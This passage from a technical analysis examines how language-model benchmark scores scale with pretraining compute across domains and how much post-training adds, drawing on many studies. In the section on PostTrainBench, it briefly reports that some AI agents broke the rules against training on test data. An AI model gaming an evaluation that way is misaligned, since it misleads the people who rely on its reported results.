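| Llama 1B | 35.1% | 0.1 |
| Llama 70B | 81.1% | 1.3 |

By this measure, scale improves knowledge much more than reasoning. But a model that already answers 81% of questions correctly has few mistakes left for reasoning to fix, so the gain from reasoning understates how well large models reason. Judged by how often it changed answers for better or worse, reasoning improved considerably with scale. The smallest Llama model changed 53% of its correct answers to wrong ones when it reasoned, while the largest changed 7%. The share of wrong answers that reasoning corrected rose from 29% to 38%.

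"Knowledge" also means different things in the two studies. Marín's knowledge test consists of mathematics questions, but Yang and colleagues found that reasoning helped most in mathematics, raising scores by 19 points on average. The average gain was 11.5 points in physics and 8.6 in chemistry, while reasoning slightly lowered scores in history and political science. Marín's flat result therefore concerns a subject that Yang and colleagues would class as reasoning, in models too weak to show much progress on it.

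Neither study settles which of the two responds more to pretraining compute. Most of Marín's models score at or near the minimum. Yang and colleagues included QwQ 32B, which its developers trained specifically to reason, and they compared models by parameter count instead of compute. Their results show that a baseline for mathematics depends heavily on whether models may write out their reasoning, so every model in a fit should be tested under the same rule.

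### Knowledge and code

Comparing knowledge with code raises another problem, because the best way to spend a given amount of compute may differ between them. Roberts and colleagues (2025) reported such a difference in the best balance between parameters and training tokens. We can look for it in the Apple team's results using the formula from the section on fitting, −ln Q = A / N^α + B / D^β. For a fixed budget C = 6ND, accuracy is highest when

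α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

Solving this with the team's fitted constants at 10^22 FLOPs gives the best number of tokens per parameter for each test.

| Benchmark | Domain | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| WebQS | Factual knowledge | 3 |
| TriviaQA | Factual knowledge | 16 |
| HumanEval | Code | 11 |
| LBPP | Code | 102 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics | 21 |

The best ratio of tokens to parameters is higher on average for the coding tests, but the two domains overlap, since HumanEval's is below TriviaQA's. The ratio varies more between tests within a domain than between the domains. The figures at the extremes, for WebQS and LBPP, are the least reliable. The WebQS figure is an extrapolation, because the team trained no models with fewer than about 10 tokens per parameter, and all the models scored low on LBPP.

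A ladder trained at 20 tokens per parameter is therefore close to the best balance for GSM8K but further from it for WebQS and LBPP. This can make one domain look less responsive to compute because of how the developers split the budget between parameters and tokens. Code also made up only 15% of the Apple mixture, so a coding test that benefits from more tokens may just need more code.

### Social science

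There is less evidence from base models outside exam subjects, mathematics and code. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) studied three tasks in which language models simulate human behaviour, using the DCLM models that Held and colleagues released. Loss fell steadily with the logarithm of compute on all three tasks between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOPs, which suggests that social simulation responds to general training. But the models were too weak to establish how loss relates to the measures social scientists care about, so there is no midpoint to compare with those of other domains.

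## How much post-training adds in each domain

Developers post-train almost every model before the public uses it, so the last step of the procedure is to measure how far a post-trained model scores above the compute-only baseline. This post-training gain has two parts:

gain = (base model − baseline) + (post-trained model − base model)

The first part comes from targeting during pretraining and is close to zero for an untargeted base model. The second comes from post-training. Most studies compare a model with its own base model, so they measure only the second part.

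### Points, logits and equivalent compute

At 10^23 FLOPs, the base model scored 55% in K and 20% in M, the invented domains from the section on fitting. Suppose post-training raises both scores to 60%.

| Domain | Base | Post-trained | Gain in points | Gain in logits | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 55% | 60% | 5 | 0.20 | 2.2 times |
| M | 20% | 60% | 40 | 1.79 | 160 times |

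The last column is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to rise to give the same improvement. On the baseline's straight line, it is

10^(gain in logits / slope)

M gains 0.81 logits for every tenfold increase in compute, so 1.79 logits correspond to about 2.2 tenfold steps, or 160 times the compute.

The slope is in the denominator, so the same gain in logits converts to more compute in domains where pretraining helps less. With the Llama-2 slopes from the first section, a gain of one logit is equivalent to multiplying compute by 23 on HellaSwag but by only 4.7 on MMLU. A large compute-equivalent gain can therefore mean that post-training helped a lot or that pretraining helps little.

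The figure for M is also an extrapolation far beyond the data. A base model with 160 times the compute would use 1.6 × 10^25 FLOPs, but the largest model in the example used 10^23. If we replace the logistic curve with the power law that fitted the same scores, K's gain hardly changes (2.3 times), but M's becomes 1,600 times. Even with the logistic curve, moving M's slope by one standard error in either direction changes its gain to about 60 or 770 times. It is safer to compare domains in logits and to convert to compute only when base models have reached the post-trained score. For M, we can say only that matching that score would take far more compute than the tested range covers.

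Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies the same conversion to reasoning training in real products. This training uses reinforcement learning to make a model work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers fitted a sigmoid relating compute to the scores of one developer's models, found the compute at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score, and divided it by the compute of the model's non-reasoning counterpart. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gain from OpenAI's GPT-4o to o1 was equivalent to using about 9 times as much compute. Gains on two mathematics tests were also around tenfold. For Anthropic's Claude models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times.

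These figures measure what reasoning training added to models that already had ordinary post-training, so they don't measure the distance from a compute-only baseline. Epoch AI had to guess which models shared a base model, and it calls the estimates highly uncertain. It also says a very large gain corresponds to a purely fictional training run, because there isn't enough text to pretrain a model many orders of magnitude larger than today's.

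### The capability boundary

*Prescriptive Scaling*, by Zhang and colleagues, is the largest study of how high post-trained models can score for a given amount of pretraining compute. It uses about 5,000 existing results, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that closed in March 2025. The researchers also tested about 2,000 models themselves, including releases up to March 2026.

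Their capability boundary is the 0.98 quantile, the score that 98% of post-trained models with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed. To find it, they fitted a sigmoid with an unequal penalty. The penalty for a model above the curve is 49 times the penalty for a model the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up toward the highest scores. They didn't use the highest score itself because a single unusual model can set it. For example, one model built on Llama-3.2-1B scored 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next best with the same base scored 8%. The first model's name includes the word "Benchmaxx", which suggests that its makers were aiming at the benchmarks.

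| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable at 10^24 FLOPs | Gain over base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% | Large |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70.0% | Small |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 56.3% | Small |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 53.9% | Large |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 53.5% | Small |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Small |

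The last column summarises how official base models compare with the boundary. Base models were already close to it on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, and this pattern held across the whole range of compute. An appendix compares each base model with its own best post-trained version, and the same two benchmarks show the largest gains. The gain on IFEval is unsurprising because base models have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The gain on MATH Level 5 is more relevant to why mathematics has progressed so fast.

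Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundary was stable by splitting the leaderboard models into four periods, fitting the curve to one period and checking it against the next. The share of new models below the curve differed from the intended 98% by 2.2 percentage points on average. The difference was 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute, so accounting for compute improves the prediction, though by less than one might expect. The boundary barely moved between periods on four benchmarks. It moved most on MATH Level 5 and, in an early period, on IFEval. Zhang and colleagues link the steady rise in mathematics to better training methods.

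They also fitted a model that uses parameter counts and release dates instead of compute. It estimates how the boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model changed between the earliest and latest dates in the data.

| Benchmark | Earliest | Latest | Change in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% | 6.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% | 1.8 |

The two benchmarks differ greatly, but not all of the rise is due to post-training. Developers now train small models on far more tokens than they did in 2022, so a recent 13-billion-parameter model has also had more pretraining compute, and often more mathematical text. The figures are also the endpoints of a fitted trend, and they are hard to reconcile with the attainable scores above. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOPs. At that compute, the curve puts the attainable score on MATH Level 5 at 54%,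 compared with 94% in the fitted trend. The curve pools models from every period, including many from before the improvements. Attainable scores in mathematics should therefore be reported with a date as well as a compute budget.

Model size still helps more in mathematics than in knowledge. In the latest period, Zhang and colleagues' estimate of how much the logit rises with model size is 0.76 for MATH Level 5 and 0.47 for MMLU-Pro. They conclude that larger models keep their advantage in knowledge, while small ones can approach the top in mathematics. That is true of the scores, which have little room left above 94% in mathematics, but not of the effect of size. On models released after the leaderboard closed, the mathematics boundary also rose mainly at the high-compute end.

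Two further analyses show that compute matters unevenly after post-training. Among closed models from the leading laboratories, scores on GPQA Diamond rose clearly with pretraining compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of AIME showed no pattern. When the researchers reduced the six benchmarks to principal components, the first three covered about 95% of the variation. The boundary for the first component rose clearly with compute, while those for the second and third were almost flat.

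This finding weakens the assumption in observational scaling laws that every component rises with log compute. If compute raises only the component shared by all the benchmarks, then differences between domains at a given scale come mostly from training recipes, as we would expect if developers' effort explained the uneven progress. But these components come from models after post-training, when recipes differ most, so the result can't show that domains respond equally to compute in untargeted base models.

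### When base scores fall as compute rises

In the boundary study, Zhang and colleagues report that base models with more compute often score lower than base models with less, whereas the best post-trained scores rise much more consistently. They conclude that compute predicts a model's potential better than it predicts its raw score. If base scores don't rise with compute, there is no baseline for measuring the gain from post-training.

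The contrast is partly due to the method. The researchers did not allow the sigmoid for the boundary to slope downwards. A high quantile of many models is also much steadier than the score of a single base model, so the base scores would look more erratic even if both depended equally on compute. The base models also come from many families, and family intercepts can absorb the differences between those families.

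Intercepts can't help when scores drop within a family, though, which does happen. In *Where and What to Reward*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested Alibaba's 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base models, then trained both with the same reinforcement learning.

| Model | MATH500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| 4B base | 71.6% | 58.5% |
| 8B base | 68.4% | 32.9% |
| 4B after training on mathematics | 79.8% | 82.9% |
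| 8B after training on mathematics | 82.4% | 87.2% |

The gap on MATH500 could be chance, but the one on HumanEval is nearly five times its standard error. A HumanEval slope fitted to these two base models would be negative, so a compute-equivalent gain calculated from it would be meaningless. Yet the larger model scored higher on both tests after each of the four kinds of training that the researchers gave both models. The larger base model probably already had the ability but didn't present its programs in the form the test expected. When a larger model in a family scores lower by more than noise can explain, it is therefore worth trying another prompt before concluding that more compute hurts performance.

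Comparing domains only after post-training would avoid the problem but bring back the targeting. Equal fine-tuning is a compromise.

The comparison between base models and the boundary is also biased because it compares typical base models with the best post-trained ones. Suppose post-training left the average score unchanged and only spread the scores out, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The 98th percentile would then be about 10 points above the average, and the comparison would show this as a gain from post-training even though the average had not improved.

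Pairing each base model with its best descendant favors popular bases, because they get more attempts. The leaderboard data include 633 entries built on Llama-3-8B and 28 on Qwen2.5-32B. If scores varied randomly along a bell curve, the best of 633 would be about 3.1 standard deviations above the average and the best of 28 about 2.0, so some of Llama-3-8B's apparent gain would come from its larger number of entries.

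This bias probably doesn't explain why mathematics gained so much more than knowledge, since both benchmarks cover much the same models. It could explain some of the difference if post-training recipes vary more in their effect on mathematics, which seems likely. A fairer comparison would use the same quantile for base and post-trained models. Zhang and colleagues plot a boundary for base models next to the post-trained one, but there are few official base models, so their boundary is hard to estimate. The median model descended from each base model would better measure what post-training usually adds.

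### How much of the gain is test format

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to separate learning to take a test from learning the subject, though it was designed mainly to test whether AI agents can carry out post-training by themselves. Each agent had ten hours and one H100 GPU to improve a small base model's performance on one benchmark. The researchers used seven benchmarks and four base models with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

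The base models were tested in two ways. The first used a chat template (the markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's) and gave no worked examples except on GSM8K. The second used worked examples without the template. The table compares these scores, in percent, with those of the developers' own post-trained versions and of models trained by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only newly tested agent that never broke the rules against training on test data.

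| Benchmark | Base, chat template | Base, worked examples | Agent-trained | Developer's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 62.8 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K | 20.4 | 45.0 | 45.5 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval | 12.8 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 71.5 |
| GPQA | 8.5 | 22.6 | 18.5 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 14.5 | 43.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 29.2 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 70.2 |

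Changing the prompt, without any training, recovers 37% of the developers' apparent gain on GSM8K, 32% on HumanEval, 51% on GPQA, 9% on creative writing and almost none on BFCL. The GPQA score rises from 8.5% to 22.6%, but both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the rise can't be a gain in scientific knowledge. Testing base models with the chat template would therefore overstate the gain in every domain, but by different amounts.

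The agents had the same time and hardware for every benchmark, so their results roughly show what equal effort achieves on each. Ten hours of training added 61 points on BFCL, 9 on HumanEval and practically nothing on GSM8K, compared with the base models given worked examples. A call counts as correct on BFCL only if its syntax and every value are exactly right, and a model can probably learn that convention quickly, so the large gain there doesn't show that function calling is the easiest subject. Rank and colleagues expect that an agent can raise the average score from 7.5% to about 30% just by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers.

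More capable agents have since achieved much more. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results for Qwen3-4B-Base, one of the four base models. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol brought it to 75% on GSM8K, compared with 82% for Alibaba's version, and to 56% on HumanEval, compared with 70%. In creative writing it reached only 14%, compared with 49%. This agent came closer to Alibaba's scores in the subjects that software can check, but an agent running Opus 4.8 had nearly the opposite profile, with 37% in writing and 29% on HumanEval. Because the agents differ so much, we can't infer much about the domains from either one's results.

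Base scores can vary widely depending on how they are measured. In the same tables, *TrainExplorer* lists 6.1% on HumanEval for Qwen3-4B-Base. Yin and colleagues measured 58.5% for the same model with a different prompt and scoring procedure. If post-training took it to 70%, the gain would be 64 points by the first measurement and 12 by the second. The two base scores differ by 3.1 logits, which is more than most of the gains in this section.

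### What the data and the rewards contribute

Most public comparisons also mix the effects of post-training with those of the stage just before it. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) separated these effects in *EvoLM* by training over 100 models through every stage themselves. The models had up to 4 billion parameters and learned first from filtered educational web pages. Some then went through continued pretraining, an extra stage on mathematical text, before supervised fine-tuning on solved problems and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

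The researchers gave several copies of one 1-billion-parameter model the same fine-tuning. The copy without the extra stage scored 6% on GSM8K-Platinum, a version of GSM8K with corrected answers. The copy first trained on 42 billion tokens of mathematical text, mixed with 8 billion tokens of web pages, scored 21%. The extra stage added 31% to the pretraining tokens and raised the score by 1.4 logits. Someone who saw only the finished models might well attribute the whole gain to post-training.

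Reinforcement learning also worked better after training on the mathematical text. Without that text, the models sometimes did worse after reinforcement learning than before, at least when the researchers took the majority of 16 sampled answers. Post-training in a domain therefore achieves more if the developers also targeted the domain in pretraining, so the two parts of the gain don't simply add up.

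*EvoLM* also measured effects outside mathematics. The table shows the gain from reinforcement learning for models trained on 160 billion tokens of web pages and then on the mathematical mix. The "other reasoning" column averages tests of code, logic, tables and common sense.

| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 12.8% → 17.5% | 23.8% → 28.2% |
| 4B | 22.0% → 27.8% | 27.9% → 29.6% |

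Training on mathematics helped most in mathematics. The larger model gained 0.31 logits in mathematics and 0.08 in other subjects. The difference was modest for the smaller model, which gained 0.37 in mathematics and 0.23 elsewhere. Mathematics scores kept rising for about eight passes through the data, while scores in other subjects peaked after two to four and then fell.

The study also gives a reason not to rely on pretraining compute alone. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 320 billion tokens and a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 80 billion both used 1.9 × 10^21 FLOPs. After identical post-training, the smaller model scored 20.1% in mathematics and the larger one 15.7%. Post-training gains at equal compute are therefore comparable only between models with a similar ratio of parameters to tokens.

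*EvoLM* used one kind of reward. Yin and colleagues varied the reward and the prompts separately, always starting from the same base model and training on 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many academic fields, or open-ended chat. The reward came from either a verifier (a program or small model that compares the final answer with a reference) or a reward model (which scores the whole response by predicting what people would prefer).

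| Training of the 4B model | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics prompts, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics prompts, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge open-ended answers and reports the share of comparisons the tested model wins, adjusted for length. Training on chat improved mathematics and code about as much as training on mathematics did, even though the chat reward never used a reference answer. Competition problems were a partial exception, as AIME scores rose from 7.7% to 14.3% after the mathematics training and to 11.7% after the chat training. Training on mathematics was much less effective for chat.

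A post-training gain in one domain can be a by-product of work on another. Here, a coding score rose by 24 points in training that contained almost no programming, so a large gain in coding may not mean that developers worked hard on coding. The gain in open-ended conversation depended on both the prompts and the reward, so its size is a better guide to the work that went into it.

Better formatting explains little of the improvement in mathematics. On MATH500, only 1.8% of answers had correct reasoning in the wrong format before training, and 0.6% did with the verifier. That drop accounts for 1.2 points of the 8.2-point improvement, and the other 7 came from fewer reasoning errors. The researchers made no such breakdown for HumanEval, where better formatting probably explains a good deal of the 8-billion-parameter model's rise from 33% to 87%. The next section covers whether fewer errors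 mean new ability.

Alibaba trained recent Qwen base models on a lot of mathematics and code, so short training on almost anything may bring those skills out. At least half of the verifiable gain appeared after only 1,000 chat prompts, which fits that explanation. Repeating the experiment on models with little targeted pretraining, such as those in *EvoLM*, would be more informative for a baseline. Post-training can also lower scores. When Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 worked mathematics solutions instead of using rewards, its MATH500 score fell to 65.8%, and its GPQA score fell from 43% to 10%.

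### More pretraining or more reasoning

The controlled experiments use small models. For large models, the closest thing to a comparison is in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), which lists scores for GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3-mini. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model at the time, and much of its improvement came from more pretraining. OpenAI trained o3-mini to reason at length, and its name suggests that it is small. The figures in brackets are differences from GPT-4o in logits, corrected for guessing on GPQA and MMMLU.

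| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% (+0.99) | 15.0% (−1.25) |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% (+0.28) | 81.1% (−0.03) |
| GPQA | 53.6% | 71.4% (+0.97) | 79.7% (+1.48) |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 36.7% (+1.73) | 87.3% (+4.21) |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% (+0.32) | 61.0% (+1.26) |
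| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% (+0.47) | 10.8% (−0.92) |

GPT-4.5 improved on every test, while o3-mini was far ahead on some and behind on others. Factual knowledge seems to come mainly from pretraining and competition mathematics mainly from reasoning, which agrees with the boundary study. But GPT-4.5 gained more on AIME than on any other test, so whatever OpenAI scaled up in that model also improved mathematics substantially. o3-mini was ahead on one coding test and behind on the other, so a single benchmark is not enough to measure the gain in coding.

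The contrast is imperfect. OpenAI describes GPT-4.5 as a step forward in both pretraining and post-training, and mentions new architecture and training data derived from smaller models. It hasn't published the compute of any of the three models, so we can't convert the differences into equivalent compute. And o3-mini's poor result on SimpleQA may reflect its size more than its reasoning training. A better comparison is o1, which Epoch AI considers a likely successor to GPT-4o with reasoning training added. It scored 47% on SimpleQA, a gain of 0.36 logits over GPT-4o, which is about a third of GPT-4.5's gain.

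According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model, and GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. On a plot against pretraining compute, such a model would sit to the left of its predecessor, and all of its improvement would count as post-training gain. If a developer uses a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, that compute should be reported with the gain, because C doesn't include it.

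Reasoning models also use more inference compute, which is the compute spent on answering. In Epoch AI's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and turning on extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20. Assuming that the newer model was the older one with reasoning training, about half of the compute-equivalent gain came from the training and half from the extra thinking. A base model that answers in a few words lacks both the training and the extra thinking. Testers can reduce the difference in inference compute by giving both models the same token limit and by reporting scores at several limits, since domains that need long calculations will gain more from a higher limit.

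Reasoning models were no better than their non-reasoning counterparts on roughly a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, and they gained little at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. On a different test of creative, open-ended answers, however, several reasoning models scored higher than GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model. It's still unclear whether the large gains in mathematics came from answers being easy to check or from the effort put into training.

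Reasoning training is also an algorithmic advance that developers could apply to many domains with little extra effort, so part of each domain's gain is progress that all domains share. The size of such progress can depend on scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* separates techniques that help models of every size, such as layer normalisation, from those whose benefit depends on compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the techniques tested gave small improvements that were the same at every scale, but these made up less than a tenth of the total. Those studies concern training efficiency in general, but the same caution applies to post-training. A method equivalent to ten times the compute for one model may be equivalent to much more or less for a model a hundred times larger.

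## Whether post-training adds ability or brings out what pretraining left

Post-training raises scores in competition mathematics far more than in academic knowledge. It may teach models mathematics that they couldn't do before, or the base models may already be able to solve many of the problems but seldom do so on the first try. In the second case, the compute-only baseline makes mathematics look harder than it is, because a score based on one answer per question misses ability that a little training would bring out.

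### Giving a model many attempts

A simple way to look for such ability is to let the model answer each question k times and count the question as solved if any answer is right. This score is pass@k. If the model is right with probability p on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For example, a model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 27% chance of failing 64 times in a row (0.98^64), so its pass@64 is about 73%. In practice, testers get a steadier estimate by drawing at least k answers and calculating what share of the possible sets of k include a correct one.

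Scoring a model on many attempts also rewards guessing. Random guessing among four options finds the right one within 16 attempts 99% of the time. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing gives a pass@256 of 23% and a pass@1,024 of 64%. A model that reasons badly but can rule out most of the numbers will do better. Programs are much safer to score this way, because code almost never passes a full set of tests by luck. Comparing two domains at the same k is therefore fair only if the answers in both are hard to guess.

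### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning in which a program checks the final answer or runs the code. The mathematics experiments used six benchmarks and started from base models, namely Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models. The experiments on code and on problems with images started from models that already had some post-training, so their results are less direct evidence about base models. Each model and its trained version got the same prompt, without worked examples.

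With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually went ahead. On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The coding results followed the same pattern, although the trained model solved at least one problem that the base model did not.

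Training can raise the average score while reducing the number of problems a model can solve at all. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score with one attempt rises from 16% to 45%, but its average pass@64 falls from 86% to 50%.

The detailed figures for Qwen2.5-7B are less dramatic. The training method was GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Omni-MATH is a set of olympiad-level problems.

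| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH, k = 1 | Omni-MATH, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, the base and trained models score almost the same at k = 256. With three of the six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried, the trained model matched or slightly beat the base model on Omni-MATH. These figures support the claim that short training adds almost nothing at large k, but not that it always reduces what the model can solve. Longer training did reduce the share of Omni-MATH problems the model could solve, by about 5 points.

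Going from 1 to 256 attempts raises the base model's score by 3.0 logits on Omni-MATH and 3.9 on MATH500, compared with 1.1 and 1.7 for the first 150 steps of training. But even with 256 attempts, the base model fails to solve nearly a third of Omni-MATH. If it had a 10.2% chance per attempt on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them, so its chance of success must vary widely between problems.

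Guessing could explain some of the base models' success. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, after removing questions that a model could guess without reasoning, they found a sound solution for 5 of 6. This suggests that the base model can solve hard GSM8K problems by reasoning, but six problems are too few to establish the same for AIME.

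Distillation gave a different result. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on written solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, clearly beat the base model at every k. Post-training can therefore add ability when the training data contains reasoning that the base model lacks. Developers often combine distillation with reinforcement learning, so a finished product's gain may include both kinds of improvement.

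### Replies from longer and broader training

Reinforcement learning may fail to extend the range of problems a model can solve because of how developers usually run it. Under GRPO, a problem provides no signal if every sampled answer is wrong, since no answer scores above the group's average. With eight samples, all the answers are wrong 85% of the time on a problem the model solves in 2% of attempts, and 99% of the time on one it solves in 0.1% of attempts. Training therefore provides little signal on the problems the model would have to learn to solve for its range to grow.

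*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method designed to address this problem. The method samples 256 answers per question to find questions at the edge of a model's ability, then fine-tunes the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them before starting reinforcement learning. Three rounds raised the models' average pass@256 on AIME and MATH500 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

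This shows that a small amount of outside help can get training past the obstacle, but not that reinforcement learning can do so alone, because the teacher may have supplied the missing reasoning. Most of the five starting models had also already been post-trained, and two of the three tests were AIME exams, where guessing inflates pass@256.

Other replies do not rely on a teacher model. Cai, Fang and colleagues cite work reporting that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning does extend a model's range, and other work that finds improved reasoning when scoring covers the steps as well as the answer. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for correct answers to newly generated arithmetic problems took it past the best of 16 attempts by the original model. But 16 attempts is a low bar, since Yue and colleagues' base models often needed tens or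 hundreds to catch up with the versions trained by reinforcement learning.

For short training runs on small open models, the evidence favours the view that reinforcement learning mostly raises the probability of solutions the base model can already produce. The evidence is much weaker for the long runs behind leading commercial models, whose base models aren't public.

The distinction also becomes less useful on long tasks. If a model gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time, it will complete the task about once in a million attempts. Raising the success rate per step to 98% raises the success rate for the whole task to 67%. The model could already do each step before this improvement, but sampling would almost never have produced a complete solution.

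### Rewards that carry no information

If training mostly brings out existing ability, the rewards may not need to identify correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. Its MATH500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Rewarding wrong answers added 24.1 points, and rewarding the right format alone added 13.8. They found that these spurious rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

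Much of the gain didn't require training. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team describes a "spurious" prompt that raised the Qwen model's MATH500 score 19.4 points above its score with the default prompt. A baseline that used the default prompt would have missed nearly all of that gain.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, lists three competing explanations:

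- GRPO limits how far each update can change the model, and Shao and colleagues argue that this limit strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. For Qwen, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code.
- The model may have memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.
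- Stronger models may simply suffer less from bad rewards, because fewer of the answers that get rewarded by chance are wrong.

There is good evidence for some memorisation. The random-reward gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. Random rewards gave only small, unstable gains on the generated arithmetic in *Reasoning or Memorization?* *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen2.5-Math's technical report acknowledges possible contamination from the MATH dataset.

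Memorised answers can't be the whole explanation, though. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same training to checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, using synthetic word problems. Random rewards added an average of 0.5 points early in pretraining and 4.3 at the end. They added 26.8 points at the first checkpoint of mid-training, after the developers had switched to a mixture that included task-focused data.

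That jump is not very solid evidence. Four of the eight runs produced it, and the average effect across twelve mid-training checkpoints ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8. A second experiment gives firmer evidence that the model's earlier training matters. Mao and colleagues trained the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The mid-training checkpoint gained more on average with both sets of answers (4.5 points versus 0.6, and 13.7 versus 2.9).

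They also replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still told the model to solve a mathematics problem and show its reasoning, the best run raised a mid-training checkpoint's score from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without that instruction, no run got above 23%. The model could not have learned any mathematics from random tokens, so the training must have made it use something it had already learned.

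Together, these results suggest that a strong response to random rewards is a sign of targeting in pretraining, although Mao and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. Qwen2.5-Math fits, since Alibaba built it for mathematics. The base model's score may not show the full effect of such targeting. The previous section's formula then includes the hidden part in the difference between the post-trained model and its base, so it counts as a gain from post-training even though it came from pretraining.

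If a base model improves a lot in a domain after training with random rewards, it should therefore receive a high targeting grade for that domain, even if its original score is close to the baseline. A small improvement doesn't rule out targeting, because the effect is so unstable.

### How little training is enough

The amount of training needed to reach a given score measures hidden ability more directly. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested how few of a model's parameters they had to train. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one.

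At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about two or three lines of text. That is far too little to teach a subject, so most of the recovered performance must depend on what the model had already learned. The parameter counts are upper bounds, since a better choice of parameters might recover the same performance with fewer.

*Bits That Count* (2026) measures information instead of parameters, using excess description length, the amount of generalisable information a model learns during training. When a model already has an ability, a few bits from a single example can often unlock much of its maximum performance. This is plausible because the missing information may be as simple as which of eight answer formats to use, which takes only three bits to specify. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops the theory for distinguishing between unlocking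 an existing ability and teaching a new one.

These measures could distinguish models that score the same on an ordinary test. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo 2 checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on the synthetic word problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other 55%. The two checkpoints would appear equally capable on a curve fitted to the original scores.

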